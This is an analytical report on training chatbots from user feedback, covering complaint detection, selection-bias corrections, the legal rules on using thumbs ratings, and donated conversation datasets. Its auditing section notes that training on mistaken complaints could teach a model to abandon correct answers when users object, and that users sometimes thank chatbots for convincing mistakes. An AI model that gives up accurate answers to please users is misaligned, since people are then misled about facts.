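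The results for planted errors are more reliable because those complaints were correct by design. For real complaints, another model judged whether the revision had done what the user asked, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human's (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors). This test would also count a revision as a success if the model obeyed a user who was wrong. Vague complaints that mentioned only that something was wrong raised Gemini's success rate on planted errors by about three percentage points instead of nine.

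Both studies found that automatic judges often preferred answers written without the complaint, but they disagree about the reason. Liu and colleagues trained models and tested them on new requests, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues only repaired existing answers. A complaint can contain everything needed to fix one answer, even if training on it does little to help a model with the next user's request.

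Many complaints apply to only one person. In the 2026 study, a model classified 47.9 per cent of the real complaints as ones that would apply to everyone who made the same request, and the researchers left out the rest. One user, for example, asked for a pasta recipe and only later said it should be vegan. Liu and colleagues trained on both kinds of complaint, which could explain part of the worse results on WildBench.

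Biased judging could explain another part, because GPT-4 graded both benchmarks. But GPT-4 also gave higher MTBench scores to most of the models trained with complaints. When a reward model compared the new answers for LMSYS directly, it rated the one written with the complaint higher 19 per cent of the time. Including the complaint in the reward model's input raised the figure to 48 per cent, which removed most of the disadvantage but didn't show a benefit. A better test would train only on complaints that apply to everyone and use tasks with checkable results, such as code that has to run.

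*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to train on complaints without writing a new answer. The model calculates how likely each token (a word or part of a word) of its original answer was, then calculates it again with the user's reply in view:

signal = ln(probability with the reply / probability without it)

Suppose a user asks for YES or NO only, the chatbot answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. When the model rescores its answer with the complaint in view, "YES" remains likely, but if the probability of the comma after it falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the comma's signal is ln(0.05/0.5) = −2.3. Training then makes the extra words less likely and leaves "YES" alone. The method depends on how the complaint changes these probabilities, so if a mistaken complaint lowers the probability of correct words, the model could learn to avoid them.

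### Correcting for who reacts

Even a perfect detector finds only the feedback that users chose to write. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 200 are not, and 2 per cent of the satisfied users and 10 per cent of the dissatisfied ones write feedback. The log will contain 16 positive and 20 negative pieces of feedback, so 44 per cent of the feedback will be positive even though 80 per cent of users are satisfied.

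If the company knows the propensities, it can correct the figure by dividing each count by the probability that such a user reacts:

satisfied users = 16 / 0.02 = 800

dissatisfied users = 20 / 0.10 = 200

Each positive reaction now stands for 50 users and each negative one for 10. The result is sensitive to errors in the propensities. If the company believed that 1 per cent of satisfied users react, it would estimate 1,600 satisfied users for every 200 dissatisfied ones, a satisfaction rate of 89 per cent.

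An auditor cannot tell from the log alone how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users are to react. The same 16 positive and 20 negative reactions could come from 400 satisfied users, of whom 4 per cent react, and 600 dissatisfied users, of whom 3.3 per cent react. Satisfaction would then be 40 per cent. The direction of the bias can also vary. About 80 per cent of the thumbs ratings in Anthropic's study of Claude were positive, whereas the feedback that Mixtral extracted from LMSYS was negative about 15 times as often as positive. The products and users differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that buttons and follow-up messages attract different reactions.

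A company can estimate propensities by asking a random sample of users whether an answer satisfied them and checking which of them had already reacted on their own. If 4,000 of 5,000 respondents are satisfied and 80 of those 4,000 had reacted, the propensity for satisfied users is 2 per cent, with a margin of error of about 0.4 points. The survey also measures overall satisfaction directly, but the propensities are still useful because they let the company weight the much larger number of reactions in the log before training on them. People who ignore the survey may differ from those who answer, so the company should report how many replied.

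The propensity must also account for the detector's recall. If 10 per cent of dissatisfied users complain and the detector finds 60 per cent of complaints, only 6 per cent of dissatisfied users appear in the data. False alarms need a separate correction, because dividing by the propensity would inflate their count too.

Reactions also vary by topic. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) corrects for this by weighting each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of the feedback. In its simplest form, this method assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic are equally likely to react. If all 1,000 users in the earlier example had asked about the same topic, the method would leave the estimate at 44 per cent. The paper also describes a version that relaxes this assumption.

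### What silence means

Two thirds of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M end after a single answer, so they have no later message to analyse. Some of those users got what they needed and others gave up, so treating silence as the same signal every time, whether approval or disapproval, would either reward answers that made people leave or punish good ones.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (March 2026) proposes a method called ImplicitRM for learning from actions such as copying an answer. It sorts answers into four groups, according to whether the user liked the answer and whether they were inclined to act:

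| | Inclined to act | Not inclined to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liked the answer | Copies it | Silent |
| Disliked the answer | Silent | Silent |

Only one group leaves a record. For every silent case, ImplicitRM estimates how likely it is to belong to each of the other three. Let y be the probability that the user likes the answer and t the probability that they are inclined to act. The probability that a silent user liked the answer is

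y × (1 − t) / (1 − y × t)

In the earlier example, y = 0.6 and t = 0.1, and 540 of the 940 people who did not copy an answer had liked it, so the result is 57 per cent. If t = 0.9, as it might be for factual answers that people usually copy into their notes, the result is 0.06 / 0.46, or 13 per cent. The absence of an action such as copying is therefore stronger evidence of disapproval when satisfied users normally take that action.

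ImplicitRM trains one model to estimate y and another to estimate t. It uses their current estimates to divide each silent case between the groups, updates both models on the result, and repeats. The model that estimates y then serves as the reward model.

The assumption that users copy only answers they like rules out accidental clicks and copying a bad answer to show a colleague. The proof of unbiasedness also assumes that the estimated group probabilities are correct. This is a strong assumption because the log records only how often people copy, which is y × t. An answer that 6 per cent of users copy could have y = 0.6 and t = 0.1, or the reverse. The formulas treat y and t symmetrically, so both explanations fit equally well. A survey of random users could show which is right.

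The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets of ratings. They simulated missing feedback by hiding all the negative ratings and some of the positive ones, then measured how much of the variation in the true ratings each reward model explained.

| Dataset | Silence counted as dislike | Best other method | ImplicitRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer | 12% | 28% | 31% |
| UltraFeedback | 15% | 48% | 52% |
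| PKU-SafeRLHF | 55% | 75% | 79% |

Most of the improvement came from no longer counting silence as dislike, and several older methods also avoid doing so. This change mattered most when few satisfied users acted. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM outperformed counting silence as dislike by about 65 percentage points when 10 per cent of satisfied users acted and by about 10 points when 90 per cent did. A language model trained with its rewards also scored higher on three safety benchmarks. None of these tests used the behaviour of real users, whose reasons for staying silent may be harder to model.

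### Checking the extracted labels

Before training on feedback from a log, an auditor should hand-label a sample for each signal and each language. The sample must include messages that the detector did not flag, because flagged messages alone can be used to estimate only its precision, not its recall. Suppose a detector flags 100,000 of a million messages, and 60 per cent of a flagged sample is really feedback, which suggests about 60,000 correct detections. If 5 per cent of a sample of unflagged messages also contain feedback, the detector has missed about 45,000 cases, and its recall is about 60,000 / 105,000, or 57 per cent. Where possible, the auditor should also ask some users what they meant, since outside labellers can only judge the text.

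Auditors should then break down the error rates by group. Suppose 10 per cent of English speakers and 10 per cent of Polish speakers complain, but the detector finds 70 per cent of the English complaints and 30 per cent of the Polish ones. The measured complaint rates will be 7 and 3 per cent. The company might conclude that its Polish answers are better, and it would have fewer Polish corrections to learn from.

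The auditor also needs to determine whether a complaint concerns the answer or the user's own prompt. One way is to show raters the request and the answer without the complaint, and ask whether the answer followed the request. If it did not, the complaint is fair. If it did, and the user then added a requirement, as with the vegan pasta, the company should not mark the answer as bad. It might use the complaint to personalise later answers for that user, or to teach the model when to ask a question before answering.

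A last check separates accurate but unwelcome answers from bad ones. If a chatbot says that Canberra is the capital of Australia and the user replies "No, it's Sydney", a detector will correctly report a complaint, but training on it would teach the model to abandon correct answers when users object. Someone should check the facts without seeing the user's reaction. Nam and colleagues point out that developers can also be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand. In that case the explanation needs work, but the content should stay the same. Thanks and praise need the same check, because users sometimes thank chatbots for convincing mistakes and for help with harmful requests.

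## What a thumbs click permits: chatbot terms and the law

A company may have no right to train on user feedback, even if the feedback is accurate, representative and harmless. That right depends on the terms in force when the user clicked, the user's settings, and the law that protects that user. At several companies, the click itself allows training on a conversation that the user had kept out of training.

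### What goes with the click

*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the published policies and settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026. All five companies reserved the right to train on consumers' conversations and offered a way to refuse, though DeepSeek did not clearly describe its default or its opt-out. At least two, OpenAI and xAI, could still train on a whole conversation if a user who had refused gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in it.

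OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* confirms this for ChatGPT, and X's help page about Grok confirms it for xAI. Anthropic and Google make similar exceptions. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the company will train on rated conversations even if the user has opted out, and its *Is my data used for model training?* states how long it stores them. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) has an exception for people who have turned off Keep activity, the setting that saves their chats and allows training on them.

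| Chatbot | What the company takes with the click | Stated storage period | Overrides a refusal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | The entire conversation | None for feedback | Yes |
| Claude | The entire conversation | Up to five years | Yes |
| Gemini (Keep activity off) | The last 24 hours of chats, with uploads and data from connected apps | Up to three years once reviewed | Yes |
| Grok on X | The conversation and related data | None for feedback | Yes |

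Google's exception is the broadest because it covers a period of time rather than one conversation. Someone might ask Gemini about a rash in the morning, upload an employment contract at noon and give a thumbs-down to a recipe in the evening, and under Google's wording the feedback could include all three chats. Anthropic does not combine a rated conversation with the user's other conversations, and it excludes raw files from connected services unless the user has copied their content into the chat. But Anthropic normally stores conversations for 30 days when a user refuses training, and one click on a thumbs button can extend that to about 60 times as long.

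These rules are unclear for private modes. Anthropic promises not to use incognito chats to improve Claude, but it also reserves the right to train on any conversation a user rates. It does not explain which rule applies when a user gives an incognito chat a thumbs-down.

The exception also applies in some workplaces. According to the business version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company does not train on business customers' data by default, but it may do so after an employee clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The customer can switch these buttons off for the whole organisation, and a firm that handles confidential files has good reason to do so.

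A click can release less than this. In the version of Copilot built into its office apps, Microsoft collects only the thumbs-up or thumbs-down until the user presses Submit, which sends the prompt and the answer. Microsoft asks separately for the chat history and any files, and shows a preview where it can. The user can therefore report a bad answer without sharing the earlier conversation.

### What users know and accept

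Christakis's claim in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* that the override happens "without warning the user" is too strong for at least two companies. An OpenAI help page shows a ChatGPT feedback form with a note that the company may train on the current chat. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) reported that Anthropic told users about the training in a dialog box when they gave feedback. For Grok, Christakis found the warning on a help page but not beside the opt-out setting. The on-screen wording matters more than the terms, since few people read the terms before they click.

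No large representative survey has asked chatbot users what they believe happens to their conversations, let alone to the ones they rate. Christakis cites the two closest surveys, both from 2024. In a Consumer Reports survey of over 2,000 American adults, 45 per cent thought that chatbot companies should never store health information, and fewer than 29 per cent accepted its use for training. Deloitte surveyed nearly 4,000 American consumers and found that 62 per cent of those who used generative AI were willing to discuss personal medical topics with a chatbot. Many people would therefore share health information that most people do not want used for training.

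Christakis also reports that 76 per cent of participants in a British study lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. He gives no sample size and credits the figure to different papers in two footnotes, so it deserves less weight than the surveys.

### Consent and legitimate interests in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal ground for every use of personal data. The two realistic grounds for training on feedback are the user's consent and the company's legitimate interests. Legitimate interests can justify using data without consent, unless the interests and rights of the people concerned outweigh them.

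Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the user must give it through a clear action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count, so a company cannot obtain consent through an opt-out default. The company must also be able to prove later that the user consented, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

A thumbs-down is an action, but it ordinarily means "this answer is bad". It could count as consent to training if the app showed an explanation of that use at the time of the click and gave the user a real choice, such as sending the rating without the conversation. A sentence in the terms would hardly be enough. Whether a click is valid consent can therefore depend on the version of the app.

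Legitimate interests involve a three-part test, which the European Data Protection Board, the body that brings together Europe's data protection authorities, applied to AI in its Opinion 28/2024. A company that wants to train on rated conversations would have to work through it as follows:

1. **Is the interest lawful, clear and real?** Making a chatbot more accurate probably qualifies. "Improving our services" may be too vague.
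2. **Is the use necessary?** If the rated answer and its prompt would serve as well, the company has no need for the other 40 messages in the conversation.
3. **Do the users' interests outweigh it?** This depends on how private the content is, what users could reasonably expect, and what protection they have.

The Board accepts that AI developers can rely on this ground, but only case by case. It warns that publishing the required information does not by itself mean that people expect a use of their data. It also lists measures that can weigh in the company's favour, such as removing identifiers, leaving time between collection and training so that people can object, and offering an unconditional opt-out.

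Google relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for using Gemini chats and feedback to improve its models, but on consent for using voice recordings. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne accepted legitimate interests as a basis for AI training when it refused to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. That basis is harder to justify for private chatbot conversations, because their writers never published them.

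People can object to a use of their data that rests on legitimate interests, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. xAI tells European users that they can object to training in their settings. If switching training off counts as an objection, a later thumbs-down does not give the company compelling grounds. The company would have to treat the click as new consent, which would have to meet the stricter standard. On this reading, the override is hardest to defend in Europe for users who switched training off.

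In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that companies may develop AI on the basis of legitimate interests, with an unconditional right to object. The amendment would strengthen the case for training by default, but it would also make overriding a refusal harder to justify.

### Sensitive data and other people

The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin, sex life and a few other subjects. A company can use such data only under one of a few exceptions, and legitimate interests is not one of them. For private conversations, the most plausible exception is explicit consent. Opinion 28/2024 does not examine this question, so a company that trains on conversations about depression cannot rely on it for an exception.

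Storing whole conversations makes the problem worse. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects data together and cannot separate the items at the time, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set if even one item is sensitive and no exception applies. If a user mentions her epilepsy in the third message of a conversation and gives a thumbs-up to a packing list in the twentieth, a company that stores the whole conversation has a record about her health, which it would not have if it stored only the packing list and its prompt.

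Users also write about relatives, colleagues and patients, who have rights under the GDPR too. A user can't consent on their behalf. Under Anthropic's terms, users promise that they have all the permissions needed for what they type. This promise may help the company in a dispute with the user, but it doesn't show that the people the user wrote about consented.

### Arguments over opt-out defaults

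Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* argues that opt-out should be the default because consumers' real interactions make training data broader and more diverse. It gives thumbs ratings as an example of what models can learn from. On this view, a company that uses only volunteers' data will learn mostly from unusual people, and its models will serve everyone else less well.

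An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. A chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 300 are programmers. Under an opt-in default, 20 per cent of the programmers and 5 per cent of the others agree, so 60 programmers and 35 others are included. Programmers make up 63 per cent of the training data. Under an opt-out default, 10 per cent of the programmers and 3 per cent of the others refuse, and programmers make up 28 per cent, close to their true share of 30 per cent. Weighting could correct the opt-in data, but the 35 non-programmers who agreed would have to represent all 700.

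The opposing argument is that most of the extra people never chose to take part. Stanford researchers led by Jennifer King, whom Christakis cites, found that all six large American developers they examined trained on consumers' chats by default, so switching to a competitor does not help much. They also criticise OpenAI's setting label, "Improve the model for everyone", because it appeals to users' guilt without explaining what happens to their data. Refusing can also be inconvenient, because Gemini users who turn off Keep activity lose their saved chats and cannot easily return to earlier work.

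An opt-out default does not guarantee representative data either. Microsoft itself does not train Copilot on data from users in Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea or Vietnam, or from people who are not signed in. The argument is even weaker for thumbs ratings, because very few users click them, whatever the default.

The argument also doesn't settle whether a click should override a refusal. People who refuse training may well rate answers differently, so leaving them out could bias the data. But the company can ask them when they click whether they will share the conversation, and count the rating in its overall statistics even if they decline. It can then estimate the bias by comparing the positivity rates of people who share their conversations and people who don't, without training on data from anyone who refused. Christakis recommends that a click never silently override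 an opt-out.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, covering both pre-training and later stages. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of models already on the market have until August 2027. In the Commission's template for the summary, providers state whether they trained the model on users' interactions with it and whether they used data from their other services. The summary will show that a company used its users' data, but not how many ratings it used, what those ratings rewarded, or how many came from people who had refused to let their data be used.

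The Act's stricter rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or grade students. Developers must document where training data came from and the original purpose of collecting any personal data. They must look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. If a system keeps learning in use, they must limit such feedback loops as far as possible. A recruitment tool that learns from recruiters' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would be a clear example of such a loop, because recruiters can rate only the candidates it shows them.

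These rules do not normally cover a general chatbot, so they would not have required OpenAI to check its thumbs data before the April 2025 update. Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, so companies need to check the amended text before relying on either date.

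### Changed terms and children's data in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead protects consumers by acting against unfair or deceptive practices. In February 2024, its staff warned that a company may break the law if it starts using people's data for AI training and tells them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms.

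The principle goes back to a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses. The company had promised not to rent out customers' data, then rewrote its privacy policy and rented out data it had collected under that promise. The settlement required it to get customers' consent before applying such changes to data it had already collected.

Anthropic's 2025 change avoided the most obvious form of this problem. According to *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the new terms cover only new or resumed chats, and existing users had to make a choice before they could continue. But "resumed" is broad enough that if someone adds one line in 2026 to a conversation from 2024, the current setting governs that conversation.

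The FTC can also require a company to delete models. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, told users it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, but it was on by default for most of them. The company also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In a 2021 settlement, it agreed to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. Deleting only the photos would have let the company keep benefiting from having used them.

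Children's data carry the most specific rules. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, online services that are meant for children, or that know they are dealing with a child, need parents' consent before collecting personal data from anyone under 13. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, collected data from children as young as eight through a diet app. In 2022 it agreed to pay $1.5 million and to delete the algorithms it had built from the data. Revised rules, which companies had to follow by April 2026, require separate consent for giving children's data to others for AI training and forbid keeping the data indefinitely.

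Teenagers fall outside that law. Each EU country sets the age, between 13 and 16, from which children can consent for themselves online. Microsoft does not train Copilot on data from signed-in users under 18. OpenAI lets parents control whether data from a linked teenager's account is used for training, but does not limit its feedback exception to adults. It is therefore unclear whether a 15-year-old's thumbs-up can override a parent's refusal.

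### The Lee Luda decision

South Korea's data protection authority examined a broad statement of purpose when it issued one of the first penalties against an AI company for its use of personal data. The company, Scatter Lab, ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, which analysed relationships using private KakaoTalk messages that users uploaded, often exchanges with a partner. In December 2020 Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old woman. The company withdrew it within three weeks, after offensive replies and complaints about privacy.

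Scatter Lab had trained the chatbot's language model on about 9.4 billion sentences from the messages of some 600,000 app users, without removing or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses. It had also built a database of about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties. Luda's replies came from this database, so a user could receive a sentence that a real woman had sent to her boyfriend.

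Scatter Lab relied on the apps' privacy policies, which users had accepted by logging in and which listed "development of new services" as one purpose of collecting data. In April 2021 the authority rejected this argument. It found that people who upload messages for relationship advice could not foresee from that phrase that the company would use the messages to build a chatbot, and that logging in did not show they had agreed to this use. The new use therefore went beyond the purpose for which Scatter Lab had collected the messages.

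The authority found other breaches too. Scatter Lab had collected data from about 200,000 children under 14 without a guardian's consent, handled information about people's sex lives without separate consent, and kept the data of people who had closed their accounts. It had also posted 1,431 sentences containing first names on a public code-sharing site. The penalties came to 103.3 million won (about $92,000 at the time), or roughly 170 won for each app user whose messages the company had used.

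Chatbot companies are in a better position than Scatter Lab in one respect, because people who rate an answer know they are using an AI product and sending its maker an opinion. But a phrase like "improve our services" is no more specific than "development of new services". The case also shows why an auditor has to trace data to their source. An auditor could have found the phone numbers by reviewing Scatter Lab's training files, but would have had to check the apps' login screens to learn what users had agreed to.

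### Checks on each record

Permission can differ between two ratings of the same answer, so the auditor has to check each record. Seven pieces of information are enough to check for most of the problems above.

| Check | What the company should know | When to leave the record out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terms | The version that applied, and the notice on screen at the click | They did not allow this use |
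| Setting | The user's choice on training at the time | The user had refused and did not clearly agree again |
| Region | Where the user lived | The company lacks a legal ground there |
| Age | Stated age, parental controls, signs of a child in the text | The user was too young, or a parent had refused |
| Sensitive content | Health, religion, politics, sex life and similar subjects | The law requires explicit consent and there is none |
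| Other people | Names, contact details, recognisable stories | The company cannot remove the details |
| Withdrawal | Deletions, objections and changed settings up to the day of training | Any of them covers the record |

Two people who clicked on the same day in September 2025 could have been under different terms, so the date of a click is not enough to identify which terms applied. Wheeler (2025) reports in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that Anthropic's new privacy policy took effect on 25 September 2025. The European version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) took effect on 28 September, or when the user accepted it if that was sooner, and the general version is dated 8 October.

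The version of the terms also determines which kinds of feedback the company can use. ABC News' *One Tech Tip* reported in 2024 that a thumbs click gave Anthropic "explicit permission" to train on a response. An older British version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* ruled out training on private conversations except after feedback or a safety review. The company could therefore use a thumbs-down both before and after the change. A user who only rephrased a request had not rated or reported anything, so the old terms gave the company no clear permission to train on that implicit feedback. Under the new terms, permission depends on the user's setting.

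The company must store the user's training setting as it was at the time of the click, because it may have changed since. If nobody recorded it, the safe course is to treat the user as having refused, even if the default setting allows training.

Suppose a woman in Germany has turned training off. She asks a chatbot how to talk to her brother about his drinking, and gives the answer a thumbs-down. The terms allow training on rated conversations, so an auditor who checked only the terms would approve this one. But she refused training in her settings, and the feedback form contained only a question about what was wrong with the answer. The conversation also concerns her brother's health, and he has not agreed to anything. The company should leave the conversation out of training. It could still count the thumbs-down in its statistics, and write an invented conversation with the same fault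 if it wants to correct the model.

Classifiers can find sensitive content, but they miss some of it. If 100,000 of a million rated conversations are sensitive and the classifier finds 95 per cent of them, 5,000 stay in the data, or about one in 180 of the conversations that pass. People should therefore read a sample of these. They should also look for indirect signs, since a question about the side effects of a particular drug can reveal an illness that the user never names.

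These checks change the data, because removing sensitive conversations takes out much of the feedback on mental health and relationships, where Anthropic found potential harm to be most common. The remaining ratings may look safer but give the company less information about the conversations in which it most needs guidance. After removing records, the auditor should check again whose feedback remains, and the company can fill the gaps with conversations that people have deliberately donated.

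### Withdrawal after training

Before training, a company can honour a withdrawal by finding the record and deleting it, but it may be unable to find the record if it has removed the link to the user's account. Google explains that deleting one's activity does not delete chats that reviewers have already seen, because those chats are no longer connected to the account. Under the GDPR, a person can supply extra information, such as a copy of the conversation, to help a company find their data. They would not need to do this if the company gave each record a random code and stored the codes separately from the conversations.

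A trained model contains no separate record of a person's feedback to delete. Each example changes a very large number of weights slightly, and later examples change the same weights again. The company cannot subtract one person's contribution without knowing how all the later training would have gone without it. The only sure method is to retrain the model without the record, which for a large model costs far too much to do for each request.

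Dividing the data reduces retraining only when few people withdraw. If a company trains 20 small reward models on separate twentieths of its feedback and averages their scores, one withdrawal requires retraining only one model. But if 100 randomly chosen people withdraw, each model has only about a 0.6 per cent chance (0.95^100) of needing no retraining, so the company will almost certainly have to retrain nearly all of them. Researchers have also developed methods that adjust a trained model to remove the influence of particular data, but it is difficult to prove that the removal is complete.

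Feedback spreads further than most data, because a reward model trained on it shapes a language model whose answers may help train the next language model. Deleting the original click would not undo any of these later steps. Similarly, OpenAI's next model still mentioned goblins after the company removed the reward for mentioning them.

Companies therefore limit what they promise. Christakis notes that opting out generally applies only to future training, and that Anthropic's opt-out may not affect training already under way. Similarly, withdrawing consent under the GDPR does not make earlier training unlawful. But if the permission was never valid, authorities can order a company to erase the unlawfully used data, according to Opinion 28/2024. If that is impossible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided the measure is proportionate.

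How much a withdrawal matters after training also depends on whether the model can reproduce what the person wrote. Under the same opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant. Christakis describes a 2026 study in which researchers got Gemini 2.5 to reproduce 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book. He says a private chat would be harder to extract because an outsider does not know how it begins. He adds that there are few documented cases of chatbots revealing one user's conversation to another.

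How a company uses the feedback affects this risk. If the company trains the language model to imitate a rated conversation, the training makes the model more likely to produce that text. If the company trains a reward model instead, that model outputs only a score, so it cannot reproduce the conversation, although it may still have learned from it.

If a company holds each rating for 60 days before using it, most withdrawals are simple, because it can completely leave out anyone who changes their mind in that time. It can also train each new reward model from the current records instead of continuing from the last model, so that later withdrawals take effect in the next version. The company should also record which ratings went into which models. Otherwise, if it discovers it had no right to a group of ratings, it cannot tell which models it may have to retrain or delete.

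## Three collections of donated conversations

A company that cannot use a conversation from its logs can ask people to donate theirs. In data donation, a person deliberately gives their own conversations or ratings for a stated purpose, knowing what will happen to the data. Researchers have collected chatbot conversations with users' agreement in at least three ways. One group offered a free chatbot, another built a browser plug-in, and a third paid people for copies of their ChatGPT histories.

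WildChat is one of the two collections in which researchers have looked for feedback in users' follow-up messages. To build it, the research institute Ai2 ran two free public chatbots from April 2023 to April 2024, one using GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4. Users didn't need an account, but they first had to accept an agreement on how the researchers would collect, use and share their conversations. The collection began with a million conversations and has since grown to 4.7 million.

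Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, who sorted conversational feedback into five types, also built the plug-in, which they describe in *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024). It records a user's chats on several websites, including ChatGPT. A banner shows that it is recording and has a button to stop it. The plug-in keeps each conversation on the user's computer for 24 hours, then uploads it for release in a public dataset. Users can also give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a conversation and, on some sites, to single answers.

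Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) describe the third collection, InVivoGPT, in *Bowling with ChatGPT*. They recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research. Each participant had at least 100 ChatGPT conversations over at least 90 days. Participants requested a copy of their data from OpenAI and gave it to the researchers, who received 138,000 conversations with 825,000 exchanges in total. Participants had to share their conversations but could choose whether to share the file that lists the answers they had rated.

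| | WildChat | ShareLM plug-in | InVivoGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What people were told | Terms for collecting, using and sharing chats | Chats will be public and could identify them | The risks of donating ChatGPT data |
| What they could hold back | No procedure described | Any chat, by pausing or by deleting it within 24 hours | Ratings and other optional files |
| Withdrawal | No procedure described | On request, but others may keep copies | No procedure described |
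| Payment | Free use of the chatbot | None | $5 for conversations, $1 for ratings, $6 for the rest |
| Removal of identifying details | Detection software; IP addresses replaced by codes | Automatic script | Profile file not collected |

### Removing a chat after donating it

ShareLM gives users the most control, but it publishes every conversation they do not delete, so the delay before publication protects only people who review their chats. In a test with ten participants, half used the plug-in's window to rate or delete conversations.

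Withdrawing a chat becomes much harder after the dataset is released. Don-Yehiya and colleagues warn users that somebody has very likely saved an old version. To remove a published chat, users also have to supply the random code that the plug-in gave them, so someone who has uninstalled the plug-in may be unable to prove which chats were theirs. WildChat's users had no accounts, so it would be difficult to check whether a particular conversation belonged to the person claiming it.

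*sharetrawl* is a 2026 dataset of 244,484 conversations from public share links. Everyone who downloads it must agree to delete any conversation that the maintainers report as removed, but this works only if people comply. The dataset is a poor model of consent, since someone who creates a link to show a friend a funny answer has not agreed to donate the conversation.

InVivoGPT avoids the problem of copies because the researchers do not release the data. They keep it on secure servers and will delete it within three years of finishing the project. If a donor changed their mind, the researchers could remove everything that person gave.

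Donors can also limit a donation in advance. With *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024), a tool for donating WhatsApp messages, people choose which groups to include and whether to give messages from the past two months, the next two or both. Collection then stops automatically. A chatbot company could offer similar choices by topic and date, so someone could donate their programming questions and keep their conversations about a divorce private.

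### Who took part

Ai2 says that WildChat mainly attracted developers and others connected with IT, and that anonymity may have encouraged conversations people would avoid elsewhere. Some may have used WildChat to avoid putting their own OpenAI accounts at risk. Of InVivoGPT's 300 donors, 61 per cent were male, 63 per cent were under 35 and four were 65 or older. Half lived in the United States, where the European right to a copy of one's data does not normally apply, so they depended on OpenAI choosing to let them export their data.

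WildChat's size is also misleading. Karnam and colleagues count 2.6 million users, of whom nearly 95 per cent had a single conversation. The average was 1.8 conversations per user, but the standard deviation was 248, so a few users had enormous numbers. If all of a user's conversations were alike, an average over conversations would be as informative as one from this many equally active users:

effective number = n / (1 + (s / m)²)

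Here n is the number of users, m is the average number of conversations per user, and s is the standard deviation. The result is about 140 for WildChat and about 130 for InVivoGPT, where m is 461 and s is 531. Both are low estimates, because one person's conversations differ from each other. Some of WildChat's heaviest "users" may also be many people sharing one internet address. Still, an auditor should cap the number of conversations from each user before drawing conclusions about what users in general want.

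### What the donors agreed to

A donor's consent to research or public release does not by itself permit a company to train a commercial model on the data. The clearest case is InVivoGPT, whose donors consented to a research project that promised not to share their data with third parties, so a chatbot company would have to ask them again before using the ratings.

Karnam and colleagues had GPT-4o label the conversations, which meant sending them to OpenAI. They reasoned that OpenAI already had the chats, and they used an education account whose data is not used for training. A donor might still have taken the promise to mean that nobody outside the research team would process the data, so a donation form should name any outside service that will.

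ShareLM's terms come closest to permitting commercial training. They describe the dataset as a resource for "both model developers and researchers" and promise the most permissive licence that each chatbot's own rules allow. But a licence to copy text does not settle whether a company may process the personal data in it. The terms also describe conversations with "open large language models", although the plug-in supports ChatGPT, which is not an open model. An auditor would have to decide whether someone who accepted those terms had agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations too.

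The full ShareLM collection contains 2.3 million conversations and combines the plug-in's chats with older datasets, including WildChat and PRISM. The people in those datasets accepted different terms, so checking ShareLM's terms alone would not cover the whole collection. Each record lists its source, so an auditor can trace the permission.

For WildChat, the auditor needs the exact text of the agreement, because "use" could mean research alone or include commercial products. Ai2 trained a research model, WildLlama, to predict users' messages as well as the chatbot's answers in these conversations, so the model learned to produce the kind of text in which people disclose private details.

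### Personal information left in WildChat

In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) looked for personal details left in WildChat after its researchers had run software to remove them. They ran a different detector, from Microsoft, on 5,000 English conversations, no more than one from each internet address. It found personal information in over 70 per cent of users' queries, including 48 per cent of translation requests and 16 per cent of requests to edit code. The original software relied on fixed rules and often missed details in non-standard formats.

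Most of the detections behind the 70 per cent figure were names of people and organisations, and many of these belonged to fictional characters, so the figure does not mean that a reader could identify most users. The detector also mistook pieces of code for web addresses. Every supposed bank account number was something else, usually an access key for an online service, which is also sensitive. The team dropped the passport category because it had many errors, although one flagged number was real.

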